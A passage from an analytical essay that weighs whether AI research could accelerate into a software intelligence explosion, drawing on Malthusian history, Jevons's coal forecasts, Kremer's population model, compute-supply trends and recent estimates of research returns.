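They also argue that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness. A model can pass a law exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's job, and some of what it lacks can come only from being used in practice. Finding out how patients fare five years after a treatment takes at least five years, however quickly an AI system proposed the treatment. In later pieces, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects (May 2025) and asked whether AI could even slow science by increasing scientific output without increasing progress (July 2025).

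Those who expect AI self-improvement to slow down have good historical support. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, notes that electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms first had to redesign factories and reorganise work. He still expects AI to change the economy profoundly within 25 years.

But the objection is mostly about AI's effects outside the laboratories that develop it. A laboratory that trains a better model can use it for research at once, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' disagreement about the economic future comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will progress. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still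 expect a software intelligence explosion.

Malthus's check did not depend on slow adoption, and it affected people who had adopted nothing new. Slow adoption is more like the long education that Condorcet thought people would need before they limited their families. In AI, it most affects the revenue loop, in which sales are supposed to pay for the next generation of chips. If hospitals, banks and factories take ten years to reorganise around AI, those sales will come late, and laboratories will have to rely on investors or better algorithms in the meantime.

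## Does a scarce resource stop the process? Food then, computing power now

Malthus carried his two ratios forward 225 years, which takes them from 1798 to 2023. He started from an illustrative world population of "a thousand millions", very close to what historians now estimate for 1800, so his figures are easy to compare with what happened.

### The ratios in 2023

The table sets each quantity at 1 in 1798.

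| Year | Population if unchecked | Actual population | Malthus's food | Actual food (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1798 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1898 | 16 | 1.6 | 5 | under 2 |
| 1948 | 64 | 2.4 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1973 | 128 | 3.9 | 8 | 4 |
| 1998 | 256 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 2023 | 512 | 8.1 | 10 | 11 |

Nobody measured the world's harvest in 1798, so the last column is a reconstruction. The average person now has nearly 3,000 calories of food a day available, and in 1800 the figure was probably between 2,000 and 2,400. With eight times as many people, that makes the food supply ten to twelve times as large. (The harvest itself has grown by more, because farmers feed much of it to animals.)

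Malthus's tenfold increase, which he had thought far too generous, was therefore about right for 2023, though partly by luck. Food production was far below his line in 1898 and 1948, then grew by nearly 2% a year from 1973 to 2023, about four times as fast as the line.

The population figures differ far more, with three doublings in 225 years against nine in his table. But Malthus never expected the 512 billion people that nine doublings would have produced, since he thought something must always hold population down. His theory predicts that population would grow about as much as food, leaving people no better fed than before. Food increased elevenfold and population eightfold, so on these totals alone he looks nearly right, as most of the extra food went to feeding extra people.

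The timing of population growth is much stronger evidence against Malthus, who held that people multiply faster when they are better fed. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen below 1% by 2023, although food per person had risen by about a third over that period. Growth slowed most in the countries with the most food, because couples there had fewer children. Hundreds of millions of people still went hungry in 2023, but hunger had not caused the slowdown.

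### Whether the mechanism worked before 1800

Malthus was more accurate about the past than about the future. If he was right, countries with better soil or tools should have had more people, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this across countries for the years 1 to 1500. More productive land and more advanced technology led to denser populations but had no significant effect on income per person. Income figures for the year 1000 are very rough, so the study could have missed a small effect, but the general pattern is the one Malthus described.

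England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. The simplest version of their method starts from the equation

*W* = (1 − *α*) × *A* × (*Z*/*L*)^*α*,

where *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity (not algorithmic efficiency, as elsewhere), *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent *α* measures how much crowding lowers wages. If *α* is one half, for example, halving the number of workers raises wages by 41%.

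Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before about 1600.

Then wages and population began to rise together. Productivity grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows no gain between the fifteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, but it conflicts with other evidence, including Robert Allen's estimate that farm productivity more than doubled between 1500 and 1850. If the newer figures are right, progress had been exceeding the old limits for two centuries when Malthus wrote. This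 would have been hard to see because rapid population growth was holding wages down in the late eighteenth century.

Higher wages also raised population growth much less than Malthus supposed. In England, a doubling of real incomes raised it by only three to six percentage points per decade. In the earlier plough example, the population grew by 2% a year when people had a fifth more food. At the English rate, a fifth more income would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to population growth, so the gain in income would last for generations.

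Because population responds slowly to wages, even slow progress can keep people better off. Suppose *α* is one half and productivity grows by 2% a decade. Population must then grow by 4% a decade to keep wages from rising. On the English estimates, population grows that fast only when wages are about 1.6 to 2.5 times the level at which it would stay constant. Labourers therefore live above Malthus's minimum for as long as the progress continues, even though his law still holds.

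### How farmers got more from the land

Until well into the twentieth century, most of the extra food came from new land. Settlers ploughed up the American prairies, the Argentine pampas and the Russian steppe, and the world's cropland has grown three- or fourfold since 1800. Godwin's guess that three quarters of the habitable earth was uncultivated was not far off. Railways and steamships carried food from the new land to people who lived far away. An empty field in America was no use to a labourer in Surrey in 1798, but by 1914 Britain was importing about four fifths of its wheat.

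Since 1961, the world's cereal harvest has more than tripled, while cropland has grown by less than a fifth. The gains have come from higher yields. English wheat yields have risen from about 1.5 tonnes per hectare in 1800 to around eight today.

Fertiliser was the largest single cause. Crops need nitrogen, and farmers in 1798 got it mainly from manure and from plants such as clover, both of which took up land. Malthus knew this, which is why he thought ploughing up the pastures would ruin the soil. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had turned his method into an industrial process. Factories could then supply nitrogen that had previously required farmland. Crops grown with synthetic nitrogen now feed between two fifths and half of the world's people. Condorcet had wondered about an art of converting the elements, and making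 fertiliser from air is a fair example of it.

Fertiliser would have achieved less without plant breeding. Traditional wheat is tall, and when it gets a lot of nitrogen its heads grow so heavy that the stalks fall over. In Mexico in the 1940s and 1950s, Norman Borlaug and his colleagues bred short, stiff varieties that stayed upright. India adopted them in the 1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

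Condorcet was therefore right that new methods would increase the food supply, but they took a long time. Synthetic fertiliser arrived in 1913, 115 years after Malthus's essay. A population doubling every 25 years would have grown to 24 times its original size by then, while farmers were producing perhaps twice as much food as in 1798. Farmers kept up with the three doublings that took place over 225 years, but they could not have kept up with the nine that would have occurred if the population had doubled every 25 years.

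### Jevons and British coal

People escaped the limits of land partly by depending on fossil fuel, which powered ammonia plants, tractors and steamships. The English economist William Stanley Jevons had already argued that fuel would be the next limit. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he observed that British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year, from 84 million tons in 1861. At that rate, it would reach 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961. By 1970 the country would have burned over 100 billion tons in total, more than geologists thought lay within 4,000 feet of the surface.

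Jevons expected coal to become expensive as miners dug deeper, rather than run out, and he thought this would end Britain's growth within a century. He considered petroleum as a replacement but dismissed it because the supply was too small and uncertain.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at about 290 million tons, and in 1961 the country burned less than a tenth of what Jevons had projected. He was right that the growth in coal could not last, and right to worry that the United States, with far more coal, would overtake Britain. But British people kept getting richer by burning oil and gas and building engines that did more work with each ton of fuel.

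Jevons argued that better engines alone would not save coal, because they make power cheaper, so people find more uses for it and burn more fuel than before. AI companies behave similarly. Each year they need much less compute to reach a given level of capability, yet they buy more chips.

Malthus and Jevons each judged a particular resource fairly well, but treated it as the only way to meet a need. People eventually found other ways to get nourishment and mechanical work. Can laboratories similarly get what they need from chips while using fewer of them?

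### Why research uses so much compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

Experiments take so much computing power because researchers can't reliably predict from theory what will work. To find out whether a change improves a model, they usually have to train one version with the change and one without. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so promising ideas need bigger and more expensive tests.

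Suppose a company adds a million AI researchers but no chips. The researchers can propose far more changes than before, but they cannot test them all at full scale. They could choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If this works well, thought substitutes for compute. Otherwise the two are complements, and the extra researchers spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

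AI agents that do research also use chips, somewhat as Malthus's extra people ate food. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Better algorithms help by letting each agent run on less compute. But if agents use half the chips and experiments use the other half, even reducing the agents' use to zero would free only enough compute to double the experiments.

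Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model described earlier, and acknowledges that it could prevent a software intelligence explosion.

### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how well researchers and compute substitute for each other. They combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

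*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

Here *γ* sets the relative weight of compute, and *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The two inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When *σ* equals 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). The table shows how research effort grows as labour increases, with compute fixed and *γ* equal to one half.

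| Increase in labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If *σ* is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort. The condition for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on *σ*. If the inputs are substitutes, the returns to research, *r*, need only exceed 1. If *σ* is exactly 1 and *γ* is one half, *r* must exceed 2. If the inputs are complements, progress accelerates indefinitely only if discoveries get easier as they accumulate, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

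Nobody can observe *σ* directly, so they inferred it from what companies buy. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down should increase its compute per researcher by a factor of 2^*σ*. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from the rental rates of chips.

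Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had bought far more of it for each employee. The estimated *σ* was therefore 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A laboratory with 3,000 units of research compute can run three full-size experiments if training a leading model takes 1,000 units. If the next year it has 9,000 units but a leading model also takes 9,000, it can run only one. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they have no substitute. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour and experiments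 are almost perfect complements.

The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, although the second version is supposed to measure that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted. They admit that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 compute on experiments suggests a very different ratio, though the two figures may define research differently.

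The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, *σ* fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, and the first estimate was above it. The data come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they can't show whether AI researchers would be better at learning from small experiments.

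The ability to learn from small experiments may be the most important unknown. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether progress explodes. But if each generation of AI can learn from smaller experiments than the last, the effective number of experiments would keep rising on the same chips, much as higher yields produce more food from the same land.

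### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss the most valuable discoveries. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same performance (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

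Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Including other people's estimates for untested improvements still left the total gain below a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. Before 2017 the standard language model was a type of network called an LSTM. It has since been replaced by the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute used in 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much as an early transformer.

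A second improvement also grew with scale. In 2022 researchers found that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Correcting the balance contributed another factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. With the smaller improvements, the combined factor was 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the two improvements that depend on scale.

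Algorithmic progress may depend on chips much more than it appears to. At the smallest scales, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware over a similar period. Some of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from running the same algorithms on more compute. A company without more chips would also struggle to discover the next transformer, because the new design's advantage might barely show in a small test.

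However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the factor of 352. Their total still falls short of Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5, which better data or other improvements might explain. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

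An extreme case shows what dependence on scale would mean for a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

But they also give a reason to doubt that research must work this way. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for other kinds. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

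In the late nineteenth century, American farmers had plenty of land and few workers, so they adopted machines that let one man harvest more acres. Japanese farmers had very little land, so they adopted fertiliser and rice varieties that produced more from each field. Someone who had seen only the American farms could easily have concluded that agricultural progress required ever more land. The history of AI since 2012 could mislead us in the same way about computing power, because laboratories have mostly had a growing supply of it.

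### How fast the supply is growing

So far, no laboratory has had to work with a fixed stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

Computing capacity has grown because chips have improved and spending on them has risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the annual growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49 shows that spending on chips must have grown by about 68% a year. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same rate, new capacity would still double every 1.7 years.

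The computing power used in training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips. Part of the difference comes from longer runs, and part from companies giving a larger share of their chips to a single model. A leading laboratory can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in a year while the world's stock tripled. Taking a larger share is like ploughing empty land, and it has a similar limit. A company with 5% of the world's chips would have 80% after doubling its share four times, and could not double it again.

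Money is another constraint. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and that this rate was quadrupling every year. Five more years at that pace would take its spending past the current output of the American economy. Like Jevons's 2.6 billion tons, this is a projection nobody should expect to come true. The companies that build the largest data centres are already near the limit of what they can pay for out of income. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

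Electricity is a constraint mainly because new supply is slow to build. AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's demand. Other sources can supply more, but power stations and data centres take years to build, and local opposition has stopped some projects altogether.

Data may also be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering the text that models first learn from, which looks like a one-time gain, and producing exercises for later training, which companies can expand and partly automate. The stock of human writing is therefore rather like land, in that companies can't manufacture more of it as they can exercises with checkable answers.

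Some of these shortages hardly matter if companies have enough time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long they must wait for each further expansion.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
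| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, and Epoch AI concluded that growth in compute would soon slow. The leading laboratories have not yet slowed. The forecast put growth in OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, but by November 2026 the company's spending on compute was growing threefold a year. Builders can also work faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although the much larger sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity.

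Chip factories can be delayed even when there is enough money to build them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that the 2025 earnings of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, could have covered three years of capital spending by TSMC, which makes them. TSMC could build more factories if it were confident of selling the chips, but the factories would still take time to open.

### Land or fertiliser

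Compute is manufactured, so over ten years its supply can grow, like that of fertiliser. Over six months its supply is nearly fixed, like that of land, because a company can do little more than divide up the chips that already exist or are about to leave the factory. The better comparison depends on how quickly software improves.

In Forethought's fast case, *r* is 3 and software efficiency doubles ten times in about 80 days, which makes the software about a thousand times as efficient. That is too little time to build a new data centre, let alone a chip factory. Even if the world's stock of chips triples every year, it grows by only 27% in those 80 days. In a slower example from the same argument, ten doublings take 5.8 years. Even if the stock of chips grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would by then be about 200 times as large.

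A shortage of compute is therefore most likely to interfere with the fastest explosions. If experiments and researchers are complements, a software explosion would start, run short of compute for experiments, and slow to the pace at which factories can supply chips, but it would not stop. AI could also speed up the supply by improving chip designs or planning construction, though people or robots would still have to do the building.

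The history of food is less reassuring than optimists sometimes suppose. Farmers found substitutes for land, but they had more than a century to do it, because population grew at only a third of the rate in Malthus's table. An explosion in software would need substitutes for compute within months. However, AIs would be doing the research at many times human speed, and the substitute they need may be a better way to learn from small experiments, which they could develop without anyone building a factory.

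## Do discoveries get harder faster than researchers multiply?

Even with all the compute it could use, a laboratory would slow down if each discovery took more research than the last and its workforce grew too slowly to compensate. Human population growth is a very long-running example of how workforce growth can offset the rising difficulty of discovery. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas.

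### A model that combines Malthus and Condorcet

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, took one assumption from Malthus and another that Condorcet would have liked. The Malthusian one is that technology determines how many people there can be. In the model, income per person is

*A* / *P*^*α*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population and *α* is the share of income that goes to land. People multiply when income is above some minimum and decline in number when it is below, so income always returns to the minimum. Kremer considers one third a generous figure for *α*. With that value, technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people at the same income.

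The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since any number of people can use an invention, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *g* × *P*,

where *g* is the inventiveness of an average person. Together, the two assumptions give

*Ṗ*/*P* = (*g*/*α*) × *P*.

Population's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. If it takes 1,000 years to double from 100 million to 200 million, the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. This growth has an elasticity of 2 and reaches infinity at a definite date. In this model labourers stay poor, as Malthus argued, but the extra people he thought would cancel every gain make the next gain arrive sooner.

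### A million years of population growth

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population going back a million years. In the line that best fits them, annual population growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people. The table's last row adds figures for 2023, thirty years after he wrote.

| Year | Population | Annual growth from then on | Growth on Kremer's line |
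|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 8.1 billion | under 1% | 4.2% |

The early figures are guesses based on archaeology, and wars and plagues interrupted the pattern several times. Still, nobody doubts that growth was tiny before farming and rose enormously afterwards. The model fits surprisingly well until about 1960 for one with so few parts.

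The pattern broke after 1960, when growth slowed. Kremer's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the slowdown was a real change or noise, but another three decades of data have shown that it was real. The 1960 model that Thorstad cites had extended the same curve to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

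Kremer argued that because people take time to raise children, population can't keep up once technology improves quickly enough, so incomes rise. Richer couples then have fewer children. On this account, the acceleration ended because better technology stopped leading to more people, not because people ran out of ideas. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that discoveries had become too hard.

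### Regions separated by the sea

World population and technology rose together, so it is hard to tell from the long record which caused which. Kremer's second test uses the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have had more advanced technology by 1500. He set the model to match the Old World and calculated what it implied for the other regions.

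| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Larger regions also had more advanced technology. The Americas had farms, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer put the odds of five regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120.

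The odds exaggerate the strength of the evidence, because large landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order. The model also predicts the sizes of the differences poorly. It matches the Old World only if people are about six times as inventive as the world population figures suggest, and even then it gives the Americas only a sixth of their actual density. The comparison makes it more likely that larger populations help invention, but it is a poor guide to how much.

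### Why the old loop could accelerate so easily

Kremer's simple model assumes that discoveries never get harder. The research equation drops that assumption, and with the whole population as research effort it becomes

*Ȧ*/*A* = *δ* × *P*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

If *α* is one third, *P* is proportional to *A*³, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(3*λ* − *β*). Progress therefore accelerates whenever *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds one third.

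In the basic argument about AI, *r* has to exceed 1. This threshold is higher than the one for population growth because each improvement adds fewer researchers. Doubling the level of technology in a Malthusian world eventually produced eight times as many people, while doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run only twice as many AI researchers. So thousands of years of accelerating population growth don't show that AI research would accelerate. Population growth could have sped up even if discoveries were getting harder much too fast for a software intelligence explosion.

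Kremer worked out values for the two exponents from modern growth rates, and they imply an *r* of 2, well above the AI threshold. But he counted the whole population as research effort, and since the 1930s the number of researchers has grown far faster than the population.

### Research productivity since the 1930s

The standard evidence on this comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it. They usually estimate that number by dividing research spending by the earnings of university graduates.

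Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they found that keeping up that pace took the 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad mentions. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

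The table gives their estimates for several fields. The last column converts them into *r*, on their assumption that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Where they measured research effort in two ways, the table gives both results.

| Field | Period | Annual change in research productivity | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 5 |
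| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 0.9 |

According to a summary of the study by Chicago Booth, the business school, corn and soybeans needed almost 24 times as many researchers to keep yields growing at the same pace. Medicine shows a similar decline, but cancer research first became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. In the mid-1980s, each clinical trial on breast cancer was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people; by 2006, the figure was less than one. Discoveries in a young field can get easier before they get harder, and AI research may still be young enough for them to get easier.

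The word "harder" can mislead here because Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages. They admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing by a factor of about three million, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 18. Each researcher in 2014 was therefore adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors a year as a researcher in 1971.

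The row for chips is therefore the most surprising in the table. Research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole, yet *r* is 5, by far the highest in the table, because the number of transistors doubled five times for each doubling of research effort. Those returns were high enough for an intelligence explosion, had chips been able to do the research, so chips are a poor example for sceptics who cite the 18-fold figure against one. Corn is a better example, because at an *r* of about 0.2, no loop of the kind proposed for AI would accelerate.

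### Slower progress without an end

Growth can stay steady while discoveries get harder because it is the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If research productivity halves every 13 years, as it has in the American economy, the number of researchers must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. This is roughly what happened through most of the twentieth century.

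Suppose instead that the number of researchers stops rising in an economy where productivity grows by 1.5% a year. If *β* is 3.4, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the United States, growth falls to about 0.75% after 20 years and 0.25% after a century. Diminishing returns alone slow progress but don't stop it. Productivity still reaches 1.7 times its starting level by the end of the century, compared with about 4.5 times at the old rate.

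Condorcet hoped that teachers would always compress what they teach fast enough to keep up with new knowledge. Work by Benjamin Jones, which Bloom and colleagues cite, seems to weaken that hope. Jones found that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams than they used to. He concluded that people now have to learn more before they can contribute anything new.

A country cannot double its number of researchers every 13 years forever, especially when its population has stopped growing. AI matters so much to this argument because it could supply the missing researchers. Whether it would do so fast enough depends on *r* for AI. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use different methods to study whether AI research could accelerate on its own.

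### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three links and multiply their strengths. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates on its own.

The first link is *r* itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. The second is how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rises as algorithms improve. Across existing models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. Nobody has properly measured the third link, which is how much research effort rises with each point. They therefore calculate that it would have to rise by about 15% per point.

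This figure is less arbitrary than it looks. If a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points and each point adds 15% to research effort, effort grows to about 1.9 times its original level, slightly less than the doubling needed to keep progress steady when *r* is 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, moving from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points, which implies a gain of 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, roughly half of what the threshold requires.

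The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean at most 4% per point. Helping staff also speeds up research by less than the full gain in their productivity, because much of research is running experiments on chips.

But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the feedback may have been getting stronger. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the feedback is probably getting stronger, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

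The threshold is also uncertain. By one of the listed estimates, efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of making a model is included. If that were right and research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the observed 9% would already exceed it.

### Two thresholds

Tadepalli uses trends rather than surveys to estimate the two versions of *r* in his model, both of which must exceed 1. One is for efficiency, meaning how much work AI does on tasks it can already perform, and the other is for capability, meaning how many tasks it can perform.

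Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, giving the most weight to the compute used to run models. The pooled estimate is a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second, so each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that steady progress requires.

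Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the laboratories has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do half the work at first, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

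He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to extra compute, which would not be available in a software intelligence explosion. He also assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on others. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, far above the threshold.

Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges and calculated both returns each time.

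| | Best estimate | 95% of draws | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

He warns that 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, not the probability of one. He chose the ranges for the draws to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would change the figure. The more useful result is that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. When he sorted the draws into fifths by how fast efficiency improves, none of the slowest fifth produced an explosion, and 85% of the fastest fifth did.

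The capability estimate assumes that the mix of short and long tasks among METR's 96 matches how AI researchers spend their time. It may not, because METR's test designers chose the tasks. A laboratory with a larger share of very long projects would take longer to automate.

### Why the results differ

The two papers could easily both be right, because they estimate the strength of the feedback loop at different stages. Cunningham and colleagues find that it was too weak to sustain acceleration between early 2025 and mid-2026, when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli estimates how strong it would eventually become if recent trends continued and the human share of research kept shrinking, and finds that an explosion is about as likely as not in simulations.

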